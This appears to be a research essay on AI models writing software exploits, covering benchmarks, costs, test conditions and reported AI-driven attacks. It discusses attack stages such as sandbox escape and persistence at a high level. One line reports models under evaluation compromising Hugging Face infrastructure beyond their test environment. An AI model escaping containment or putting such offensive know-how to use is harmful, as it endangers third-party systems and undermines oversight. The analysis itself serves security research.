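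People were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 were unknown. A typical Linux computer would have had fewer than 948 of these flaws in the code it runs, since the kernel contains much optional code that any one machine never uses. All the exploits require the attacker to have an account on the machine or to be running code there already.

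The same system produced only 166 exploits when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a fair comparison of the two models' overall ability, but it doesn't isolate exploit writing, because the models also had to find the flaws. Some of the difference must come from GPT-6 Cyber finding more flaws to exploit.

The exploits included at least 10 previously unknown techniques, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Earlier models had mostly relied on known methods. If these techniques really are new, models are no longer limited to what known methods can exploit. Specialists outside OpenAI can best judge whether they are, since people who write exploits privately may already know techniques that haven't been published.

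### 81 Firefox flaws

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, compared with 14 for Opus 4.6 in March. The two searches may have differed greatly in size, but by November other models had removed hundreds of flaws from the browser.

These 81 results are evidence that the model can find flaws, not that it can write exploits. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI supplied evidence and reproducible tests for the flaws, but these are not necessarily working exploits. The model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought. That is closer to exploitation because it requires working out what an attacker could do after triggering a flaw. The Firefox findings are easier to trust than the Linux total because Mozilla rated their severity, while the Linux total comes from OpenAI's own tests.

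## What an exploit costs compared with a bug

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that exploiting flaws in Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 had cost about ten times as much as finding them. In a later test on Windows, a working exploit cost about 16 times as much as a crash from the same set of flaws. But Microsoft had already patched those flaws, and finding a new flaw costs more than reproducing an old one. For Mythos Preview, exploiting a flaw may have cost well under ten times as much as finding it.

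### Counting the failures

The cost per success is everything spent on an experiment, failed attempts included, divided by the number of successes:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{total spending}}{\text{number of successes}}$$

In the first Firefox test, about 350 attempts cost about $4,000, or $11 each. Two of them worked, so each working exploit cost about $2,000, including the failed attempts. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on two successes. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about $550 to $16,500.

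ExploitGym shows that the cost of successful attempts alone can be misleading. Wang and colleagues estimated the average cost of each model's attempts, both for the successes and for all 898 bugs. To account for failed attempts, the last column below multiplies the average for all bugs by 898 and divides the result by the number of exploits. The main defences were turned off in these tests.

| Model | Average successful attempt | Average attempt | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
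|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | 120 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | 54 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | 7 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $9.02 | 12 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $21.76 | 15 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $6.39 | 4 | $1,435 |

Ranking the six models by cost per successful attempt gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by cost per exploit, which includes the cost of failed attempts. GLM-5.1 was the cheapest by the first measure and the most expensive by the second. This is probably because a weak model succeeds only on easy bugs, which take little work, while its failed attempts on hundreds of other bugs still cost money. GPT-5.5's successes cost more because they included harder bugs.

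A model with a lower cost per exploit isn't necessarily better. Opus 4.7 cost a third as much per exploit as Opus 4.6 because it gave up early, but it exploited fewer than half as many bugs. Spending more on Opus 4.7 might not have raised its total above seven exploits.

GPT-5.5's $259 figure also depends on what counts as a success. It captured 210 flags, at $148 each, if we include those it reached through the wrong bug. With the defences on, only 21 of its exploits still worked. Dividing the original $31,000 by 21 gives about $1,480 per working exploit, excluding the cost of the second round.

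ExploitGym has no cost figures for Mythos Preview, but ExploitBench does. The model's 123 runs cost an average of $203.93 each and achieved code execution on 18 bugs, which works out to about $1,390 per exploited bug. With automatic reminders, that figure rose to about $2,300, because the runs cost almost 50% more and the model exploited two fewer bugs.

Mythos Preview exploited the WebAssembly flaw that Lee and Brumley used as their case study in all three runs, at a median cost of $43, about a thirtieth of its average cost per exploited bug. GPT-5.5's only success in Codex CLI without reminders cost $17.80, but all its runs in that harness cost roughly $1,230. The $50 that Heelan paid for the hardest QuickJS exploit also covers only the successful run.

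GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Mythos Preview cost a similar amount per exploited bug when failed attempts are included, but GPT-5.5 exploited one bug and Mythos Preview exploited 18.

### Crashes and exploits on Windows

The Windows study gives the cleanest comparison because Mythos Preview tried both to crash and to exploit the same 21 flaws. Xiao and colleagues report that its PoCs for 18 flaws cost about $2,200 in usage fees, or $122 each. Its exploits for eight flaws cost $15,700, or about $1,960 each, 16 times as much as a PoC.

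Most of that gap comes from the amount of work involved rather than the lower success rate. The exploits cost seven times as much in total as the bugs, and there were a little under half as many.

The study doesn't make clear whether the $15,700 includes the $2,200 for the PoCs. If the $2,200 is separate, going from patch to exploit cost $17,900 in total, or about $2,240 per exploit. If it is included, the exploit stage alone cost $13,500, or about $1,690 per exploit. The ratio is between 14 and 18 either way.

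Crashes can be even cheaper with a small model. In ExploitBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered five V8 bugs for about $100 in total, or $20 each, but it never built an exploit primitive from any of them.

However, these costs are for reproducing known flaws from their patches. Someone looking for a new flaw has no patch to work from and must also pay for the searches that find nothing.

### The price of a new flaw

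Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for bugs in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of less than $20,000. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

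The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40 findings in total, each cost up to $500, which is about four times as much as a Windows PoC and a quarter as much as a Windows exploit.

For someone who wants only a serious flaw and has no use for the other findings, the 27-year-old flaw cost nearly $20,000, about ten times as much as a Windows exploit. That flaw, as described, only crashes the machine.

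Mythos Preview also searched FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many, so the cost per vulnerability is unknown. They expect one of the flaws, which is 16 years old, to be hard to turn into a working exploit.

An attacker who wants a zero-day exploit has to pay to find some flaws that can't be exploited. If each new flaw costs $500 to find and one in five is exploitable, finding an exploitable one costs $2,500 on average. That is more than Mythos Preview's average cost of writing a Windows exploit.

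Anthropic's tenfold estimate is plausible for Opus 4.6, but hard to check. If an exploit costs $2,000, finding a flaw would cost a tenth of that, or $200, and finding the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities would have cost about $4,400. Anthropic's statement gives the ratio but not the total cost of finding them, and the $2,000 figure could be several times too high or too low.

The gap seems smaller for Mythos Preview. An exploit cost about $1,390 in V8 and $1,960 on Windows, roughly three to four times the estimated $500 for an OpenBSD finding. This comparison is rough because it covers different software and depends on a guess about the number of findings. It does show that the ratio of 16 for reproduced flaws shouldn't be assumed to apply to new ones.

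The cost of producing a working exploit hardly changed between the Firefox test in March and the Windows test in June. Each Mythos Preview attempt probably cost far more than the $11 for an Opus 4.6 attempt, but many more of Mythos Preview's attempts worked. The Windows task was also harder because the model had no source code.

Finding web flaws can be much cheaper. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep tested models on finding flaws that let one user reach another user's data because the program never checks who owns it. GLM-5.3 cost $0.15 for each real flaw it identified, and Opus 4.8 cost $1.04.

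Those prices don't include the work of sorting correct reports from incorrect ones. Both models had an F1 score of about 24%. F1 combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of flaws found, so at least one of those shares was below a quarter. Flaws of this kind also take very little work to exploit, as in the Lunary example, so there is little reason to expect a tenfold cost gap between finding and exploiting them.

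### What another attempt buys

If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 0.6% of its Firefox attempts. At that rate, a 50% chance of at least one exploit takes about 120 attempts and costs about $1,400, while a 95% chance takes about 520 attempts and costs about $6,000.

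The formula overstates the gain from retrying when some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of two bugs and never on eight others. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts at each bug will exploit six or seven of the ten, but the model will almost certainly exploit only two. At $20 per attempt, the 100 attempts cost $2,000, which is $1,000 per exploited bug rather than the roughly $310 the formula implies.

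The same thing happened in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview had three runs at each of 41 bugs, and it got past V8's sandbox in 41 of the 123 runs, or one in three. If every bug had been equally hard, it should have succeeded at least once on about 29 of them, but it did so on 21.

Successes also clustered on certain flaws in Xiao and colleagues' reliability test on Firefox patches. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 trials, so 49 of the trials on each of those flaws only repeated an earlier success.

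Clustering matters much more to a security team deciding whether a particular bug is dangerous than to an attacker who needs only one way into a program, since one easy bug is enough for the attacker. The team can't assume that a few more attempts will give it an answer, because the model may never manage to exploit that bug.

### Costs beyond the successful project

Nearly all the figures so far cover only the model's usage fees in a finished experiment, which can leave out much of the spending. In Epoch AI's attacks with GLM-5.3, each successful attack on Firefox cost about $1,000, but dividing the total spent on Firefox by the six successes gives at least $16,700 per success. Including the failed attacks on Chrome raises that to about $33,000.

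Someone who attacked many versions could spread the set-up cost over all of them. The $1,000 is a fair estimate of the cost of one more attack once everything works, but it leaves out the set-up cost of the first.

The cost figures also leave out people's time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla engineers built their own harness on top of their existing testing system. They first watched the model work and adjusted the prompts and the harness's logic, then ran many searches in parallel.

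Checking the results also costs money. Anthropic hired security contractors to validate every bug report by hand before it went to a software maintainer. Its own researchers spent several days verifying and writing up two Linux exploits, each of which Mythos Preview had produced in a day or less.

Cost estimates that leave out the work of checking results probably make discovery look too cheap relative to exploitation, because bug reports usually need more checking than working exploits do. The difference is smaller for memory-safety flaws, which sanitizers can confirm.

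Usage fees also depend on who is paying and how. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley credits for running its models, so $203.93 is the price of a run but not necessarily what they paid. They also found that connecting directly to the model providers, instead of through an intermediary, halved their costs because the providers charged less for text they had recently processed. Most attackers couldn't have bought Mythos Preview's exploits at any of these prices, because the model wasn't on general sale.

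### Bounties and expert time

Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given bug in its deployed version of V8, even if the bug is already public. Lee and Brumley write that every bug in ExploitBench qualified for this reward. Mythos Preview's average cost per exploited bug was $1,390, about a seventh of the reward.

The model's cost is a seventh of the reward, but the two amounts aren't for the same work. To earn the reward, a researcher has to retrieve a secret from Google's own servers, while ExploitBench used fixed copies of the engine. The reward also has to compensate researchers for the risk of failing or coming second, and it reflects what an exploit is worth to Google as well as how long one takes to write.

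Carlini and colleagues say that turning a public patch into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. Mythos Preview wrote two Linux exploits from known flaws, one for less than $1,000 and the other for less than $2,000. These figures cover only the successful attempts, but more than half of the 40 attempts in that experiment worked. If the failures cost about as much as the successes, including them would less than double the cost per working exploit.

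A Windows exploit from Mythos Preview costs $1,960, the same as a 40-hour week of work at $49 an hour. The model would therefore save little money compared with an expert who needed only a few days, but a lot compared with one who needed several weeks. It would save time in either case, because it wrote all eight Windows exploits within hours and could work on many flaws at once.

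## What a success in a test environment says about a real attack

Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $1,960 each, but someone who bought one would still need a way onto the victim's computer. The model had worked from an ordinary account on a machine researchers had set up for it, where the exact version of Windows was known. Other tests gave the models different advantages, and most also restricted them, for example with a time limit. A score in such a test therefore doesn't measure the chance that a real attack would work.

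Attackers have started using AI to write exploits. In the cases that Google and other investigators reported in 2026, the targets were mainly web applications and servers, and the evidence that AI wrote the exploit was often indirect.

### Six test environments

| Test | Target | Starting material | Defences | Retries | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox test | JavaScript shell | Crashing inputs | Browser sandbox and some others removed | Five trials per category of crash | Copying a secret file |
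| ExploitBench | V8 shell | Source, patch and often a triggering test | Engine's defences on, no browser sandbox | Three runs of 300 turns, unlimited submissions | Random challenges, up to code execution |
| ExploitGym | Userspace programs, V8 shell, Linux kernel | Source, description, triggering input | Off, then on for bugs already exploited | One two-hour run, unlimited tries and resets | A hidden flag, reached through the intended bug |
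| Firefox patch study | JavaScript shell | Patch, old and new compiled engines | No browser sandbox | Three trials per flaw | Reading a secret, and failing on the patched engine |
| Windows patch study | Complete Windows Server system | Old and new compiled files, decompiled code, short advisory | None reported removed | Repeated testing on a running copy | Full control from an ordinary account |
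| Epoch AI's Firefox attacks | Complete browser | Everything public on release day, including upcoming fixes | On, including the browser sandbox | Up to 48 hours per version | Sending a visitor's file to the attacker |

Most of the browser tests used a small shell that runs the JavaScript engine by itself. On a user's computer, Chrome also runs its engine, V8, inside an outer sandbox. Of the browser tests in the table, only Epoch AI's included such a barrier. Lee and Brumley write that ExploitBench presents V8 "in the same configuration as found in real life", which is true of the engine's own defences, but the test leaves out the outer sandbox.

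### Conditions that make exploits easier to write

Removing defences has the largest measured effect. When Wang and colleagues turned on the main defences in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its 157 exploits. Anthropic's Firefox test ran without the browser's sandbox, so it can't show how many of the 181 exploits could have become part of a full attack.

The models also had exact copies of the software they were attacking. In ExploitBench, a model can run the same V8 builds as the grader and rebuild the engine with extra code that reports what is happening in memory. ExploitGym supplies the compiled program and the script that starts it. A model can therefore measure how far apart two objects are in memory and rely on that distance in its exploit. The distance may be different in another version, and the exploit may then crash the program.

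A test against a known build probably resembles a real attack more closely when the target is a browser than when it is a Linux kernel. Most people who use a self-updating browser have one of a few recent versions, and an attacker can install the same ones to practise on. Linux kernels vary much more between computers because each distribution chooses its own version and settings.

Unlimited retries can make an unreliable exploit look reliable. Suppose an exploit has to guess part of an address and is right one time in 16. If the attacker can reset the target after every crash, 50 tries give a 96% chance of at least one success:

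$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{50}\approx 0.96$$

The same exploit has about a 6% chance of working against a single visitor to a web page, and a crash may make the visitor leave or report a problem. Some services restart automatically after a crash, so an attacker can retry there too, but repeated crashes are easy to notice.

ExploitBench partly corrects for this by requiring an exploit to pass three rounds in a row. Lee and Brumley say the rule deliberately gives unreliable exploits too little credit. That is true of a single submission, since an exploit that works half the time passes all three rounds only one time in eight. But a model can resubmit the same exploit, and the grader makes new random choices each time, so the chance of passing at least once in 20 submissions is about 93%. The rule stops exploits that rarely work, but a model that keeps resubmitting could still get credit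 for one that often fails.

### Conditions that make scores too low

A skilled attacker can spend weeks on a valuable target, whereas ExploitGym's agents had two hours in the main experiment. Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs with that limit and 204 with six hours.

The two-hour limit also favoured fast models. Dividing ExploitGym's average number of requests by its average running time gives 5.4 requests a minute for GPT-5.5 and 2.8 for Mythos Preview, so the limit may have hidden part of Mythos Preview's lead.

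Lee and Brumley say that the number of turns in ExploitGym varied about eightfold between models, and they blame the time limit. But the lowest figure, 54 requests per bug, is from Opus 4.7, which gave up after an average of 14 minutes. Per minute, the fastest model made only about 2.6 times as many requests as the slowest.

Other conditions lower the scores. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per bug, included some bugs that nobody can exploit, and rejected exploits that used a different bug. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 did much better in OpenAI's harness with reminders than in the plain one.

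The missing defences raise the score and the short time limit lowers it. These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way, so nobody can convert a score of 17.5% into the success rate of a real attack.

### Which conclusions survive

Large differences between models are still informative if the models were tested under the same conditions. Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many ExploitGym bugs as Opus 4.6, with the same defences missing and the same time limit for both. The size of a lead is less reliable than the ranking because it can change with the test conditions. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4, for example, was about five times as large with the defences on.

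We can also conclude that some models can write complete exploits for well-protected software. Epoch AI's attacks worked against the whole Firefox browser, and Mythos Preview took full control of Windows from an ordinary account, so neither result depended on a stripped-down target. One genuine success is enough to show that an attack is possible, though we can't infer from these results how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

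The gap between triggering a flaw and exploiting it also remains a valid finding. It appeared in older models with and without source code, with defences on and off, and under graders written by different groups. A single badly designed test could not have produced all of those results.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that exploits none of the bugs may have run out of time or given up too early, or the bugs may not have been exploitable. A low score therefore does not prove that an attacker using the same model would fail.

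### What remains after code execution

An ExploitBench run ends once the exploit achieves code execution. Lee and Brumley state that the test doesn't grade two later parts of the work, weaponisation and reliability. Weaponisation turns the exploit into something an attacker can use, with a useful payload, ways to avoid security software and a way to keep access. Reliability means the exploit still works when the software version is uncertain or when memory differs from the test machine's. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

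For a browser attack, the next obstacle is the outer sandbox. Models can now escape it, as GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 both did in complete browsers. But the escape requires another flaw, and fixing that flaw breaks the whole exploit chain.

The attacker also has to deliver the exploit. A browser exploit needs someone to open a malicious page, and the Windows and Linux exploits that raise an account's privileges need an account or running code on the machine first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Exploits were the most common way in but accounted for only 32% of the intrusions. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks someone into giving access, accounted for 11% and email phishing for 6%.

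Once inside, a real attacker has to avoid being noticed. In a test, the target has no active defences and no security team is watching. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim organisation was the first to detect the intrusion, up from 43% a year earlier. An exploit that crashes a server several times before it works could expose the attacker.

Control gained through an exploit may also disappear when the program closes or the machine restarts. To keep their access, attackers install a backdoor, software that lets them return. Kutscher writes that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the backdoor, they may have no record of how the attacker got in.

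However, an attacker doesn't need one AI model to do all of this. Criminal groups already divide the work: one group breaks in, and another takes over to steal data or demand a ransom. The median time Mandiant measured between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance. Such groups could add an AI-written exploit to the delivery methods and malware they already have. The missing steps are therefore a good reason to doubt that a high-scoring model could run a whole attack alone, but a much weaker reason to think its exploits would be useless to experienced criminals.

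Exploits for web applications need fewer of these steps. The attacker can usually reach the target over the internet, doesn't have to persuade anyone to open anything and has no browser sandbox to escape.

### AI-written exploits in real attacks

The strongest public evidence comes from a server that attackers had left exposed, where Google's analysts found a system they called exploit_agent. It connects several AI agents to both commercial and locally run language models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Anthropic's patch studies did roughly the same with Firefox and Windows, but exploit_agent attacks real targets.

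The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian. Google believes no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

Google found the actual software, so it didn't have to infer the use of AI from the style of an exploit. It is less clear how well the system worked. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a website remotely, and the attackers may have used those to steal some of the data. A comment in the configuration file called exploit_agent a "pilot", which suggests its operators were still testing it.

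A campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, did more visible damage. Attackers exploited two PaperCut flaws as zero-days in late August 2026. Four days after the flaws became public, the security company GreyNoise observed a much broader campaign run by AI agents. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* counts 440 affected installations in 48 countries and reports that the campaign compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The installations belonged to 395 organisations, according to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026).

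The campaign's speed and scale are good evidence that software ran the attack, but not that AI wrote the exploits. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that language models were used to build the exploits, but as a belief rather than an established fact. Four days was also long enough for the attackers to copy or adapt someone else's exploit.

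Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an earlier case, in which criminals planned to use a zero-day exploit in a mass attack on a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The exploit was a script that got around two-factor authentication, the second check that some sites require after a password. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but doesn't think the model was its own Gemini.

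That conclusion rests on the script's long teaching-style comments, textbook layout and invented severity score. These are plausible signs of AI writing, although a person could have used a model to tidy up an exploit that already worked. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, a stronger claim than Google made.

The exploit would have been fairly simple. The attacker first needed a valid username and password, and the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, so there was no memory to corrupt and no primitive to build. It may never have worked in an attack. Google thinks its discovery of the plan may have prevented one, while SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the exploit's use.

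Google has more direct evidence that a North Korean group, APT45, used AI. It saw the group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check proof-of-concept exploits. This shows that the group was using AI to work on exploits at scale, but not that any particular exploit succeeded.

Other attackers use ready-made AI tools that were built for security testing. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against targets that included banks, government bodies and hospitals. Riley reports that another tool, CAIRN, was used in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. Markovic says these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adapt their tactics to the target. Google says that for now they "trade stealth for velocity", because they leave a lot of traffic and code behind. An attack may therefore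 be heavily automated without using any exploit that a skilled person would find hard to write.

The publicly reported attacks so far resemble the web tests of 2024 and 2025 more than they resemble ExploitBench. The clearest cases involve web software, and none of these reports describes criminals using an AI-written exploit to escape a browser's sandbox. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, especially since a well-written exploit has no obvious sign of who or what wrote it.

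In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation compromised Hugging Face infrastructure, which shows that a test environment may fail to contain the models being tested.

### Exploits that don't work

The number of exploits published online is a poor guide to what attackers can do with AI. The developers of PHP, a language used to build websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

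The security company VulnCheck has found the same problem on a larger scale. By mid-August, its researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, 87% of the total for all of 2025. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, but the team's most common reason for rejecting a GitHub entry is that it contains no exploit code.

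These fakes show how much the verifiers contribute in tests. A model in ExploitGym has a running target and gets immediate feedback when its exploit fails. Someone who asks a chatbot for an exploit and publishes the answer may never have run it. The fakes still take up defenders' time, because somebody has to check which published exploits are real.

### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

Google's figure for the average time from a patch's release to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means exploitation typically began before the patch was available.

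AI can't explain most of this fall, because nearly all of it had happened by 2024, when GPT-4 was exploiting simple web flaws and models were still failing at memory corruption. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

The average is a poor measure of how fast anyone can turn a patch into an exploit, because it combines zero-days with N-days. If attackers exploit five flaws 30 days before the patch and another five 16 days after it, the average is −7 days, even though the attackers who started from a patch took 16 days. More zero-day attacks would lower the average further even if N-day exploits took just as long.

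Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Markovic reports that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

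That conclusion is plausible because models improved so much over the same months, but the counts don't show what AI contributed to each attack. Attackers may have used it to find more flaws and then written the exploits themselves. Defenders with better tools may have noticed attacks they would once have missed. August is also only one month, and two of its 22 zero-days are probably the PaperCut flaws that attackers used together.

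PaperCut gives a more direct measure of speed. Riley reports that security researchers, including a team at Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. These were defenders working on server software rather than a browser, but attackers with similar models could presumably have done the same. Google suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patched flaws than to search for zero-days, since a patch gives the model a small, specific piece of code to study. An organisation that took a week to install the PaperCut fix would have been exposed for three days after the AI-run campaign began.

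## Why exploit writing lagged and what closed the gap

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could crash two thirds of the programs in CyberGym but almost never managed to exploit Firefox. The best-supported explanation is that an exploit takes several steps that all have to succeed, and models became more reliable at those steps as they got better at programming and at long tasks. Training and feedback probably both contributed to this reliability. Safety filters and the choice of tests mostly affected how large the gap looked.

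### Several steps that all have to work

Suppose an exploit takes $n$ steps, and $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ once the earlier steps have worked. The chance of completing the whole exploit is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If an exploit takes five steps and a model has a 50% chance at each, it finishes the exploit about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it finishes 59% of the time. The success rate per step less than doubled, but the model finishes about 19 times as many exploits. Someone who counted only finished exploits would see a sudden jump. For an attack with a single step, like many web attacks, the success rate would only rise from 50% to 90%, which fits with models succeeding at web exploits much earlier.

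ExploitBench recorded each step, so its results show where one model's lead over another came from. Mythos Preview got past V8's sandbox on 21 bugs and GPT-5.5 on two. Mythos Preview was 1.4 times as likely to trigger a bug, 2.0 times as likely to turn a triggered bug into an engine primitive, and 3.9 times as likely to get from there past the sandbox. Its lead of about tenfold therefore built up over several steps, and the sandbox step contributed the most. This doesn't prove the theory, because the ratios for the steps have to multiply to the total.

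The Firefox test fits less well. In that test, Mythos Preview wrote about 90 times as many exploits as Opus 4.6. It gained at least partial control 5.5 times as often and was 16 times as likely to turn that control into a full exploit, so most of the improvement came in the last step. The test also exaggerated the jump, because almost all of Mythos Preview's exploits used the same two convenient flaws.

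The formula is also too simple because it gives the model only one try at each step. Suppose an exploit has five steps, each try has an independent 50% chance of working, and the model can see which step failed and try each one up to three times. It then completes each step 87.5% of the time and the whole exploit 51% of the time. If it learns only that the exploit failed and has to restart from the first step, three attempts give it a 9% chance. The model makes at most 15 tries in either case, so most of the benefit of retrying comes from knowing which step failed.

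Agents can also switch approaches, as Opus 4.6 did when it dropped one Firefox bug for another. Retrying doesn't help if the bug can't be used to build an exploit primitive.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but steady progress at every step may not explain the jump between March and April 2026, because the Firefox figures suggest a large change at one late stage.

### Persistence on long tasks

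METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

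Models seem to have improved at long tasks around the time of the first Firefox exploits. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5, which failed the Firefox test, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which passed it twice. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real difference between the two models could be tiny. Ben Asher and colleagues suspected that persistence had helped Opus 4.6, and they expected exploit writing to improve as models got better at long tasks.

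METR's trend isn't fully independent evidence, because some of its tasks are security exercises. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of an earlier version, points out that one important range of task lengths had only 14 tasks, most of them security puzzles or machine-learning work. AI companies train their models for both. A company that improved its models' hacking skills would also raise their time horizons.

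Estimates of the pace of improvement are more reliable than estimates of any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time also depends on the tasks and the period. In January, METR (2026) had estimated it at 89 days since 2024, faster than November's 3.6 months.

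ExploitGym gives more direct evidence, since Mythos Preview kept succeeding after the first two hours and Opus 4.6 almost stopped. Later results complicate this, because a much weaker model gained proportionally more from extra time than a stronger one. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited 36 bugs in two hours and 70 in six. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 216 to 293. Speed probably explains part of the difference, since Z.ai calculated Kimi K3's time at 40 tokens per second, compared with 115 for GLM-5.3, so Kimi K3 could do relatively little in two hours.

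In ExploitBench, most public models seem to have had enough turns to get further than they did. Lee and Brumley's measurements show the number of turns rising much more slowly from step to step than the roughly tenfold increase they describe. Mythos Preview needed 139 turns on average to reach its first engine primitive and 206 to reach its first general one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 built their first engine primitives after about 155 and 161 turns, in the runs where they built one. That left them about 140 turns for the next step, around twice the difference between Mythos Preview's two averages. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different runs, but it supports Lee and Brumley's view that the turn limit wasn't the main obstacle.

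Opus 4.7 gave up early in ExploitGym, which shows that persistence clearly matters. But persistence can't be the whole explanation, because a model also has to know how to use the extra time.

### Feedback from failed attempts

Sanitizers immediately show a model whether it has triggered a memory flaw, but writing an exploit requires more information. A debugger can show what memory was overwritten and which address the program tried to use when it crashed, so the model can correct its next attempt.

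A security researcher's blog post from April 2026, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, presents this kind of feedback as the main change since 2025. People had mostly used chatbots to read a file and write a vulnerability report, and many of the reports described bugs that nobody could reproduce. Agents can run the program and learn from the result. The post describes a system in which one agent lists suspected flaws, another finds a way to reach the faulty code, a third triggers the flaw and a fourth works on the exploit. Each agent starts from the previous one's output, and the later ones can test their work against the running program, so the system can retry one step without starting again.

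The post's claim that agents make tedious mitigations "useless" is too strong. In ExploitGym, the defences still stopped most exploits, including more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's.

Some experimental evidence suggests that feedback matters. In XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview did worse without the running system than without the source code, although those tests were about finding flaws rather than writing exploits. Hundreds of broken PHP exploits also appeared online in October, apparently because people published a model's answers without running them.

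Feedback alone can't explain the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 could also test its work against a verifier, but it exploited Firefox only twice. Feedback is probably necessary for difficult exploits, and newer models are better at using it. None of the main exploit tests compared the same model with and without a debugger, so how much feedback contributes is unknown.

### Did the companies train for exploit writing?

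Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. They attribute these skills to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible because building an exploit mostly involves understanding a large program, writing code and debugging it. But outsiders can't check the claim, and even if Anthropic did not "explicitly" train for these skills, the coding tasks may have included security problems or the training text may have included published exploits.

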